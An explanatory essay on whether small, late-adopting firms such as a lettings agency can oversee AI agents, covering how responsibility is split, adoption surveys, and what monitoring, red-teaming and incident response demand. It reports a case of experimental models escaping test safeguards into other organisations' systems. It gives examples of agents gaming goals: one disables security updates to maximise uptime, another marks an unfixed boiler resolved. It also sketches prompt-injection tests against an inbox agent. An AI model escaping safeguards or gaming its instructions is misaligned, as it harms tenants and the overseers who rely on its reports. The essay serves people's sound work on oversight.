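# Whether the firms that adopt AI last are also the least able to oversee it

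## The claim, and who does what when a firm uses AI

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. They buy a product, connect it to their own files and accounts, and take on part of the work of keeping it safe. They have to decide what the system may access, check what it produces and stop it when it goes wrong. Much of AI safety relies on them doing this competently. A recurring worry is that the organisations that adopt AI last will also be the least able to do this, so that each use of AI becomes riskier as it spreads to them.

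An AI agent is a system that takes actions in software, such as sending messages or changing files, with little step-by-step approval. Suppose that a lettings agency with twelve staff, which finds tenants for landlords, collects rent and arranges repairs, starts using the same agent as a large bank. With existing products, this is an ordinary situation. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, sells an agent called Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* describes a "toggle install" inside Cowork that links the agent to accounting, payment and office software and comes with 15 ready-made workflows, including payroll planning and invoice chasing. Banks can use Cowork too. Fortune (2026) reported on roughly ten pre-built finance agents, for jobs such as credit memos and customer identity checks, which can run inside it once each firm has adapted them to its own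 risk policies and approval chains.

At the agency, setting up might take an afternoon. The office manager links the inbox and the accounts, chooses which jobs to give the agent, and decides how often it must ask for approval. The agent shows its plan before it acts. In Property118's *What does AI really mean for the letting industry?*, a manager at the lettings company Dwelly lists practical uses that include handling applicants, sorting repair requests, coordinating contractors and dealing with rent. The manager also says that most agencies have no engineers, which is plausible even though Dwelly has an interest in the answer. Nobody in a twelve-person office has AI security as a job.

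The bank has staff who can do this. In November 2026, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* described how several large and mid-sized banks responded after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test safeguards and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Several banks set up internal teams to examine their own systems. According to Reuters' sources, banks are restricting agents' credentials, limiting how long agents can keep working, and preparing backup plans in case they have to shut one down. These controls apply to agents that the banks developed themselves, but the same staff could presumably examine a bought one. Banks can also afford to train people. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes a 40-hour AI course at the bank BNY, held in paid working hours, which about 2,300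 employees have completed. The lettings agency would have to close its office for a week to put everyone through a course of that length.

### From developer to vendor to deployer

When an AI model sends a message to a tenant, three roles are involved. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells the product built around it, and the deployer uses that product in its own work, as the agency and the bank do here. One company can hold two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, is both developer and vendor of Cowork, while a property-software firm that adds a chatbot built on another company's model is only a vendor.

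The developer does most of its safety work before release. It tests the model for dangerous abilities and known kinds of failure, partly by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). It also trains the model to resist attacks such as prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in an email or web page as if they came from its user. The vendor decides which tools the agent can reach, what it records, when it stops to ask, and what the default settings are. That leaves the deployer to choose the tasks, grant the permissions, check the results, and notice and report failures.

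The labels vary between documents, which matters for a small firm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* uses "deployers" only for those who serve an agent to users. Their tasks are fairly technical: running the agent in a closed environment, giving it the least access it needs, watching for odd behaviour and keeping logs. Under these definitions the lettings agency is a "user", whose job is to decide what the agent is for and how far to trust it. A firm that buys a finished product leaves much of the technical work to its vendor, while a bank that builds or adapts agents takes that work on, so the agency has a smaller share of the work than the bank.

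Firms that buy AI agents still have some oversight to do. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for every organisation that deploys agents, including those that buy them from a third party. It recommends that they limit an agent's access in advance, define who is responsible for it, test it before use and keep monitoring it afterwards.

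No one in the chain can do all of this alone, because each party knows something different. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know the limitations of their models but not how people will use them. Deployers customise the model in the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Sharing information along the chain could fill these gaps, but the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers is fragmented.

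The division of labour is unsettled. Two industry groups published schemes for it within a month of each other, in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early cloud customers often believed that the provider safeguarded whatever they stored with it, when in fact the provider secured the cloud and customers had to secure what they put there. A lettings agency could easily make the same mistake about an AI agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control over the risk.

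### Why alignment leaves work for the deployer

Alignment means making an AI system do what its users and society intend. Developers train their models to do this, but succeed only imperfectly. Bengio and colleagues found that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that safety tests before release have become harder to trust because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

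*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example of what a misaligned agent can look like in an ordinary office. Someone tells an agent to maximise the time a computer system is running. Security updates require a restart, so the agent disables them. No attacker is involved, and the agent has followed its instruction, which didn't say to keep the updates on because any technician would have taken that for granted.

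An AI agent at a lettings firm, told to reduce the number of open repair requests, might mark a broken boiler as resolved once the contractor has replied to the email. The AI's developer doesn't know about the boiler, but whoever manages the property could notice the mistake, so catching such errors falls to the deployer however good the model is.

The deployer is also responsible for limiting an agent's permissions, since an agent with more access can do more damage. The Frontier Model Forum warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and the ability to send messages out. A malicious email can trick such an agent into forwarding confidential files to the sender. The agency's inbox agent has all three from the first day, because the agency wants it to answer strangers' questions about flats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners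 advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm that handles tenants' references and bank details would have to give up many of the attractive uses to follow that advice strictly.

A deployer's role also includes reporting faults to the vendor. The vendor can repair a fault for all its customers once it knows about it, but it depends on customers to notice and report many faults. A deployer that does neither leaves the next deployer exposed to the same fault.

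### The argument in four premises

A late adopter is an organisation that starts using a given kind of AI after most comparable organisations have. Oversight capacity is the staff, skill, access, data and authority to notice that an AI system is failing and to correct or stop it. With those two terms, the argument runs:

1. Late adopters have fewer resources and less skill than early adopters.
2. They therefore have less oversight capacity.
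3. Safe use of AI depends on the deployer's oversight.
4. Nothing else makes up the shortfall.

Therefore the risk per use rises as AI spreads to the last adopters.

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a task wrong, c the chance that the deployer catches the mistake before it does damage, and L the loss if nobody catches it. The risk per use is p × (1 − c) × L. Premises 1 and 2 together mean that c is lower among late adopters. Premise 3 requires that c makes a real difference to the result. Premise 4 requires that p and L are not low enough among late adopters to offset the lower c.

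In an invented example, an agent errs on 1% of tasks, or ten in a thousand. A bank catches nine of those ten mistakes, while an agency catches only five. But the agency may buy the agent three years after the bank did. If the agent by then errs on only 0.2% of tasks, it makes two mistakes in a thousand, and the agency, still catching half, misses one, the same number the bank missed at the start. Total harm might still grow because more firms use AI, but the argument concerns the risk of each use.

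**Premise 1**, that late adopters have fewer resources and less skill, has some support in how the industry describes its customers. Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026) calls small businesses a largely untapped market with limited staffs and little time to experiment. Even among banks, a consultant in National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances* said that mid-market institutions don't necessarily have the money to be at the leading edge. Both remarks are about size, however, and a firm can be late for reasons that have little to do with its resources. Letting Agent Today's *Letting agents very wary of AI* (2025) reported on a supplier's survey of 132 agents. About half never intended to use AI, and 72% of respondents cited the loss of human touch, which is a preference about how to treat tenants. One of Reuters' sources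 said the Hugging Face incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models, which would make some rich institutions late through caution. A comparison within one industry would refute premise 1 if it showed that late adopters have as much money, technical staff and training as early ones.

**Premise 2: oversight capacity.** Fewer resources need not mean weaker oversight, because a small firm also has less to oversee. The agency's staff may know every landlord by name and spot a wrong message at once. *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* (Ochman, 2026) gives examples of small firms overseeing AI well. A 20-person back-office company in Dallas built a tool to remove personal details, and a register of every AI workflow, before it gave staff access. A Chicago painting contractor caught an AI agent estimating a bid from floor area instead of wall measurements.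 Ochman runs Anthropic's US small-business division and met these owners at the company's workshops, so although the examples show that small firms can oversee AI, they are little evidence of how many do.

Large firms may also be worse at overseeing AI than their budgets suggest. *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (SC Media, 2026) reports a poll by ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors and security staff, in which 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could switch off an AI system during a security incident. That figure covers organisations in general, though ISACA's vice chair singled out small and medium-sized businesses as struggling. Premise 2 would fail if late adopters were as likely as early ones to check outputs, restrict access and stop a faulty system, given what they ask the system to do. Such data will take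 time to gather for AI agents, because smaller Australian firms still make little use of them, as *Letting AI act for you?* (Dynamic Business, October 2026) reports.

**Premise 3: dependence on the deployer.** A firm can have plenty of oversight and get little safety from it. The Frontier Model Forum says approval steps may create only an illusion of oversight if users passively click through them. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily, and considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. The premise could be tested by comparing firms that run the same product on similar tasks, some watching it closely and some hardly at all. Similar rates of harm in the two groups would refute the premise, either because the product seldom fails or because the people watching it seldom catch anything. In the second case, late adopters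 would be no worse off than other firms, but all of them would be poorly protected.

**Premise 4: no substitute.** This premise is the broadest, since several outsiders could in principle do what the deployer cannot. The most obvious is the vendor. Anthropic's small-business product keeps the permissions a firm has already set, so an employee who cannot see a file in the accounting software cannot see it through the agent either. Vendors seem to differ a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, of which 15 refer to a published safety framework and 10 have no safety framework documentation. Another possible substitute is the outside contractor that runs a small firm's computers. SC Media reports that such contractors are taking on more responsibility for AI risk, often without a clear framework for it.

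Regulators could help too, but they look first at firms that already have compliance departments. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes US and European banking supervisors examining AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. A lettings agency has no comparable supervisor. Premise 4 would be false if thinly staffed late adopters suffered no more harm per task than well-staffed early ones, despite their own weaker oversight. That might happen because the vendor's limits on the agent work, because someone else is monitoring it, because the product improved before these firms adopted it, or because they only give the agent tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

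## What counts as adopting late

Whether a firm is a late adopter depends only on when it started using AI compared with similar firms. A late adopter can be large, productive or a heavy user of AI. People often confuse adopting late with being small, unproductive or a light user, which makes premise 1 look more obvious than it is.

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the best-known way of sorting adopters in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which drew heavily on studies of farmers. He grouped people by how many standard deviations their adoption date fell before or after the average. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. These percentages come from the shape of the normal curve, so they would be the same for any technology.

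Adopter categories such as "early majority" and "late majority" are percentages of all the firms that will eventually adopt, and nobody knows that total until adoption is over. About a quarter of US firms now use AI. If all of them will use it one day, a firm that starts today belongs to the early majority. If only 40% ever will, five-eighths of the eventual users have already adopted it, and the same firm belongs to the late majority.

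Rogers also described late adopters as tending to have less education, less money and fewer contacts outside their own community. He thought it reasonable for someone with little to spare to wait until a new method was sure to work. This is close to premise 1, but he was mostly describing individuals, whose caution is linked to their own resources, whereas a firm can wait even when it has plenty of money.

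### Why some firms adopt before others

Economists have two main explanations for the order in which firms adopt a technology. In one, the technology spreads like an infection, as firms hear about it from existing users. If F is the share of firms that already use it, the share that newly adopts in each period is b × F × (1 − F), where b measures how easily information spreads. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to hear from, fastest when half of firms have adopted, and slow again when few firms remain. On this account, late adopters are firms that have little contact with existing users.

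In the other explanation, firms already know about the technology and adopt it when its benefit to them exceeds its cost. The economic historian Paul David used this idea to explain why American farmers took so long to buy mechanical reapers. A reaper cost the same whatever the size of the farm, so it saved money only on farms with enough grain to cut. As reapers became cheaper relative to farmhands' wages, the owners of smaller farms, who might have known about reapers for years, bought them too.

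Some evidence on AI supports the first explanation. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses European Central Bank (ECB) surveys of about 6,000 firms, and one of the surveys included a randomised trial. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), around 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors used AI, by about 18 percentage points on average. Firms that learned about competitors' past AI investments raised their own planned investment by nearly two percentage points. This effect is modest, and it may partly support the second explanation, since a firm that sees its rivals investing may conclude that AI is worth more than it thought.

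The cost-and-benefit account is more useful for thinking about oversight because it includes costs other than the price. Suppose a firm adopts when V > P + S + R, where V is the value of the AI to the firm, P the price, S the cost of setting it up and learning to use it, and R the losses the firm expects from mistakes. A firm may wait because it has no technical staff, which makes S high, but a skilled firm may also wait because it has thought hard about what could go wrong and expects a high R.

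When a vendor makes installation easier, S falls and firms without technical staff start to adopt, even though they still have nobody who can check the results. This is probably the most plausible way for the problem in premise 1 to arise. Reckless early adopters also fit the formula. They set R too low because they never considered the consequences of a mistake.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks it asks part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers December 2025 to May 2026, when 17% to 20% of firms reported using AI. The figure was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for those with four or fewer. Use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not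 change significantly among smaller ones.

AI use among small firms has since started to rise. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) shows the Bureau's overall figure reaching 24.6% in early October and 25.0% at the start of November. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because an executive order required the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its question between the surveys. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October by firm size. The rate was 40.7% for the largest firms and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees. Firms with one to four employees were at 23.3%, almost the same as the 23.8% for firms with 20 to 49, and firms with five to nine had the lowest rate, 21.1%.

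Other surveys give far higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three of them and found estimates from 18% to 78% for the end of 2025. The table adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the Census survey in more detail.

| What the figure counts, around the end of 2025 | Share |
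|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census survey) | 18% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees (Census survey) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (household survey) | 41% |
| Workers employed at firms that use large language models (executive survey) | 54% |
| Workers employed at firms that use any AI (executive survey) | 78% |

Much of the difference comes from whether one counts firms or workers. If a town has nine firms of five people each and one firm of 255, and only the big firm uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use AI but 85% of its workers are employed at a firm that does. The United States is similar but less extreme. According to Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of the workforce.

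Allen considers differences of this kind, including which firms each survey samples, the most important reason for the gap. But weighting may explain less of it than one would expect. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest estimates. Allen suggests several possible reasons for the rest. The Bureau originally designed its questions to measure significant use of AI, so respondents may still leave out trivial uses. About one in ten respondents say they do not know. The survey behind the 78% goes to senior executives, who probably know more about their firm's AI but may also feel pressure to say they use it.

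All of these surveys have problems. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of around 10% for the Census questions, although about 117,000 businesses still responded. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a Census rate of about 24% in the same month, unless the two samples contain quite different businesses.

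European estimates differ in the same way. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, with national rates from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The ECB surveyed over 5,000 euro-area firms in the last quarter of that year and found that more than 70% used AI. One likely reason for the gap is that the ECB's figure includes firms that use AI only infrequently, while Eurostat asks about a list of specific technologies.

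*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a survey of small and medium-sized firms by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Of 2,018 respondents, 61% used AI. But the OECD reached them through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, so they already did business online, and the paper warns against treating them as typical. The paper also compares official statistics, which are more informative. The share of small firms using AI rose from 7.1% in 2023 to 17.4% in 2025, while the gap between small and large firms grew from 23.4 to 34.6 percentage points.

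Small firms are falling further behind in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups is shrinking. Large firms were about 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023, and about 3 times as likely by 2025. A group that follows the same S-shaped curve a few years later will produce this pattern, with a percentage-point gap that widens in the middle and closes near the end. The figures so far can't show whether small firms will catch up or stop at a lower level.

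Which firms count as late depends on the measure. By the Census measure, hardly any American firm is late, because most firms do not use AI, even among the largest. The exceptions are a few groups, such as very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% use AI. By the ECB's measure, a typical euro-area firm that starts using AI in 2026 is already late. Almost no firm anywhere is late in adopting AI agents. Most of the evidence on "late adopters" therefore concerns small firms or firms that have not adopted AI at all, and researchers have to assume that these resemble the late adopters of the future.

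### Small, light and unproductive users

Being small is an imperfect proxy for adopting late. In the Census figures, size makes little difference until a firm has about 50 employees. Using data from before ChatGPT, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Adoption in America* that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of the same size in the same industry. Young firms tend to be small, so some of the smallest firms are also among the earliest adopters.

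A firm's country can matter more than its size in deciding what counts as late. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that 26% of Bulgarian firms with 250 or more employees used AI in 2025. Across the EU, the rate for firms with 50 to 249 employees was 30%. A large Bulgarian company that has not started using AI may be less far behind other firms in its country than a mid-sized Danish company in the same position.

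How much a firm uses AI is separate from when it started. Only 7% of firms in the ECB's survey used AI intensively, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Intense AI Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find* reports that they tended to be small, young service companies. According to Bonney and colleagues, 57% of US firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In the OECD survey, 76% of users were "AI novices", meaning they used standard products for isolated tasks.

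Light users have less to oversee. A lettings agency that connects an AI agent to its inbox and accounts in 2028 might be a late adopter with much more to oversee than an early adopter that has used AI to draft advertisements since 2023. Firms do usually seem to move from light to heavy use. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that in Australia one-off use was falling while use across several parts of the business was at its highest in seven months. But a late firm that buys a ready-made agent can skip the light stage and the practice that comes with it.

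Productivity research has contributed to the third confusion, between late firms and unproductive ones. Economists at the OECD compare "frontier" firms, typically the most productive 5% in an industry, with all the others. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016) that the productivity gap had widened since the early 2000s, and they suspected that new technology was spreading too slowly from frontier firms to the rest. This research calls a firm with low productivity a "laggard", the word Rogers used for someone who adopted late.

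The least productive firms and the last firms to adopt AI overlap only partly. In 2020, Giuseppe Berlingieri and colleagues at the OECD found that the least productive 40% of firms were on average younger and smaller than the rest. Young firms take up AI sooner, so many firms could be low in productivity but early to adopt AI. However, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found more AI use at productive firms, as well as at young ones. The ECB paper found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users, though users in technology sectors were more likely to report high productivity.

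Adoption may also change productivity, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin (2026) of the Census Bureau cites research on US manufacturers that found productivity fell after firms adopted AI and rose later, a pattern called a J-curve. During the dip, an early adopter would look badly run. Jarmin also cautions that surveys can't easily show whether AI caused the stronger performance of firms that use it.

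Management quality is the trait that would help the argument most. Well-managed firms set targets, measure results and act when the results are poor, which is much of what overseeing an AI system involves. If these firms also adopt first, late adopters will tend to be worse at checking results, which would support both premises 1 and 2.

Some evidence suggests that management matters. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen showed in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) that American-owned businesses in Europe got more out of computers than other foreign-owned ones did, and traced the difference to how the American firms hired, promoted and rewarded staff. This finding is more about how much firms benefit from a technology than when they adopt it. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was highest among dynamic young firms whose owners had more education and experience. In the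 ECB paper, family-owned and single-owner businesses were more often non-users or light users.

These signs are indirect, however, and an owner's education is only a rough guide to how well a firm is run. McElheran and colleagues also found more AI use at firms with venture capital funding and strategies focused on growth, and a start-up under pressure to grow quickly won't necessarily have careful oversight. Good management may well predict early adoption, but a willingness to take risks may predict it too.

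### Adopting without knowing it

A firm can start using AI without its managers deciding to. For example, a negotiator at a lettings agency might paste a tenant's references into a free chatbot and ask for a summary. From then on the agency's work depends on AI, even if its owner would report to the Census Bureau that it doesn't use any.

Bonney and colleagues found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Staff were therefore using AI in more than 5% of firms that reported no use in any function. The share is higher than the difference between the two figures because some firms used AI in a function but reported no use by workers. Weighted by employment, the two figures were 32% and 41%, so firms where only staff used AI employed at least 9% of workers.

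Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes ECB research in which the share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Presumably not all of them had permission. Allen notes that early workplace surveys found a good deal of AI use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT staff. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report AI use themselves, but accepts that it may remain a problem for organisations.

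A firm can therefore have two adoption dates, one when somebody first used AI for its work and another when the firm approved it. Oversight is weakest between those dates, because nobody can monitor a tool they don't know about. A cautious firm that spends two years deciding whether AI is safe enough may have had two years of unsupervised use in the meantime. It would look like a late adopter in a survey, but its caution would have applied only to the AI it knew about.

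### Four reasons for being late

The reasons firms give for not using AI vary a great deal with how surveys ask the question. Among Australian small and medium-sized firms that did not intend to adopt AI, Saadeldin reports that about 65% distrusted its decisions or wanted humans to keep control, 54% considered it irrelevant to their business and 19% did not know how to use it. NC Commerce, North Carolina's commerce department, found that about 63% of businesses not planning to use AI called it inapplicable to their operations. Around 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 7% cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. Firms in both surveys could give several reasons.

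Among firms that had considered using AI but did not use it, Eurostat found that 70% cited lack of expertise, 54% cited unclear legal consequences, and only 18% said AI was not useful. According to the AI Council at BCCI, this group made up just 11.1% of all the firms covered. Eurostat's answers look like the opposite of the North Carolina result because firms that think AI has nothing to offer rarely consider using it, so Eurostat's question leaves out most of the firms that dominate the North Carolina result.

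From these answers one can pick out four sorts of late adopter, though a real firm may belong to more than one.

Some firms adopt late because they are unable to adopt sooner. A furniture maker with 40 employees would like AI to forecast its orders, but it keeps half its records on paper and has nobody who could set the system up. Premise 1 fits this firm well, because the problems that keep it from adopting will also make oversight difficult. If the product later becomes easy enough to install in an afternoon, the firm will adopt it with the same staff and paper records.

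Even among non-users, size is a poor guide to which firms lack expertise. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports Eurostat figures showing that 10.5% of all medium-sized firms and 10.3% of all large ones give lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI. Since far fewer large firms are non-users, that is roughly 23% of large non-users and 15% of medium-sized ones. Large firms have probably considered AI more often, and may have had more ambitious systems in mind. They may also have lawyers and security staff even when they lack AI specialists.

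Other firms adopt late because they are not convinced AI would help them. A roofing company with two vans sees nothing in its work for AI to do, and it may be right, so we can infer little about its competence from its lateness. It probably has no technical staff, so premise 1 may be true of it, but that is because it is small and does roofing work, and it would be equally true if the company adopted AI tomorrow. The greater danger is that it starts using AI by accident, when a supplier adds AI to the invoicing software it already has.

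A cautious firm has looked at AI and decided to wait. For example, an accountancy practice might try an agent on last year's invoices, find that it misreads one in fifty, and put off the purchase for a year. The practice has tested the system on its own data before relying on it, which many early adopters never did. It is late because it has the skill to find the fault, which is the reverse of premise 1. The banks that slowed down after the Hugging Face incident are another example. In Eurostat's data, large firms cite privacy slightly more often than medium-sized ones, at 9.3% against 8.0%, even though fewer of them are non-users.

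However, some of the 65% in the Australian survey may be unable to adopt AI rather than cautious about it, since "We prefer to keep humans in control" is a more comfortable answer than "we don't know how it works". A firm that distrusts AI without having examined it also has no particular skill at overseeing it. The accountancy practice differs from such a firm because it ran a test.

Finally, regulation holds some firms back. A large recruitment company might want AI to rank job applicants, a use that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and its lawyers might advise it to wait until the rules are settled. Lawyers have had reason to give this advice, because the Act's high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2026 and in June the European Parliament and the Council approved a regulation to defer them. A company in this position usually has compliance staff, records and someone with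 the authority to say no, so premise 1 doesn't fit it well. Legal uncertainty can also stop a small firm that has no lawyer, but that firm is closer to being unable to adopt.

How far premise 1 holds therefore depends on how many non-users are unable to use AI. They seem to be a minority: 19% of the Australian firms didn't know how to use AI, and 22% of those in North Carolina lacked knowledge of it. But among European firms that have considered AI and not adopted it, 70% say they lack the expertise. These firms already want AI more than the roofing company does, and they are likely to adopt it sooner once products become easier to install. If so, premise 1 may describe the next wave of adopters better than the final one.

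## What a firm needs in order to oversee AI

Premise 2 depends on what oversight involves, because a firm with little money and no technical staff could still oversee AI well if the work required little of either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. They point out that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. An organisation that gives someone the responsibility without the control creates only an illusion of oversight.

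The chance c that a deployer catches a mistake in time can be split up along similar lines:

c = r × v × k × a

Here r is the chance that somebody looks at the work, v the chance that what they see contains evidence of the mistake, k the chance that they recognise it, and a the chance that they can act before the mistake does damage. Staff time mostly determines r, access determines v, skill and data determine k, and authority determines a. A firm that looks at everything and manages 90% on each of the other three catches 73% of mistakes. A firm that manages 100% on three factors and 10% on the fourth catches only 10%, and spending more on those three won't help.

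In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. For a firm that deploys AI, the nearest equivalents are red-teaming, monitoring and incident response, and each has different requirements.

| | Staff and skill | Access | Data | Authority |
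|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Someone who knows the work and has time to check it | Logs of what the system read, wrote and did | Correct answers to compare with, and enough cases to see a trend | To correct results and change permissions |
| Red-teaming | Someone who knows how AI systems fail, and someone who knows which failures would hurt the firm | A test copy with the same tools and settings as the real one | Realistic cases with invented personal details | To delay the launch |
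| Incident response | Someone reachable whenever the system is running, and someone who can do its work by hand | A way to switch it off and cancel its passwords | Records of what it did and whom it affected | To stop it without waiting for approval |

### Monitoring

To monitor an AI product, a firm first has to decide what counts as a failure. For the lettings agency's inbox agent, failures might include telling a tenant a repair is finished when it isn't, sending one applicant's references to another, and paying a contractor twice. Someone then has to make sure the product records enough to reveal these failures, read some or all of its work, compare it with what happened, and correct each mistake and its cause.

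The comparison is often the hard step. An email saying that the boiler is fixed reads equally well whether or not it is true, so the reviewer has to ring the tenant. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected difficulties of this kind for NIST, the US standards agency, from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One barrier was that reliable correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the letting agency used AI to predict which applicants would fall behind on rent, it would wait months to find out whether the predictions were right for those it accepted, and would never find out for those it turned away.

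Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds: checking whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is open to attack or misuse, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on people. The agency's office manager can judge whether a reply to a tenant is right, probably better than any outside specialist. But looking for attacks takes security skills, and checking compliance takes legal skills. The bank can give these jobs to different departments.

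Someone who checks one message at a time can also miss a pattern. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at results over days or weeks. Each of the agent's replies to applicants might look reasonable while applicants on housing benefit wait twice as long for a viewing. To notice that, somebody has to put the replies in a table and compare the groups, which is a separate task from approving each reply.

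Software can do part of the monitoring, but it leaves the deployer with more work than one might expect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, explains that a monitoring platform may supply the instruments, but the organisation still has to decide which outcomes matter, who investigates and who has authority to act, and to revise those decisions as the model, the data and its own rules change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that someone should check automated alerts before treating them as evidence that a system has got worse. If a tool sends the office manager 30 alerts a week, checking them is a new task, and if nobody does it, r is still close to zero.

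### Red-teaming

In a deployer's own red-teaming, a tester picks an outcome the firm wants to avoid, such as rent going to a stranger's bank account, and looks for ways to produce it. The tester might pose as a landlord and email new bank details, hide an instruction in a PDF reference, or make the kind of ambiguous request that tenants make every day. They record exactly what they sent and what the agent did. Someone then tightens the agent's permissions or instructions, and the tester tries again.

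Trying an attack once is rarely enough, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input. If an attack works one time in 20, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time. Ten attempts give a 40% chance of seeing it work at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 59. Repeating the attack is very tedious by hand but easy to automate for a tester who can write a short program.

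The tester also needs a safe place to run these attacks. If the product works only with the firm's live inbox and accounts, a successful attack might send a real tenant's file to a stranger. A bank that adapts its own agents can build a test copy, but the agency has one only if the vendor provides it.

A simpler test is to run the system alongside normal work without acting on its output. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published guidance for hospitals and found that many documents recommend such a "shadow deployment" before full use. This is local evaluation, a test on the deployer's own data and cases. It needs less specialised skill than red-teaming because nobody has to think up attacks, but for the same reason it mostly finds ordinary mistakes.

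The results of either kind of test apply to the version the firm tested. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they went into use. A firm that can't postpone an update has to repeat its tests quickly or assume that the old results still hold.

### Incident response

Suppose that on a Friday evening the agent emails 40 tenants the wrong bank details for their rent, and one of them rings to ask about it. Whoever answers has to work out whether this is one bad email or many, then disconnect the agent from the inbox and cancel its access to the accounts, since a scheduled job might otherwise keep running. Someone also has to warn the tenants before their rent goes out on Monday. After that, someone has to save the logs, tell the vendor, find the cause, and decide whether it is safe to switch the agent back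 on.

A small firm has some advantages in overseeing AI. Its owner can decide within a minute to stop the AI agent, whereas a bank may need to involve several departments. The staff also have the tenants' phone numbers and may know many tenants personally. But the agency probably has no one on duty on a Friday evening, when the AI agent is still working.

The agency may also have lost the ability to manage without the agent. If it let its rent clerk go after buying the agent, it can still switch the agent off, but then nobody collects the rent. That makes people slow to do so, which lowers a.

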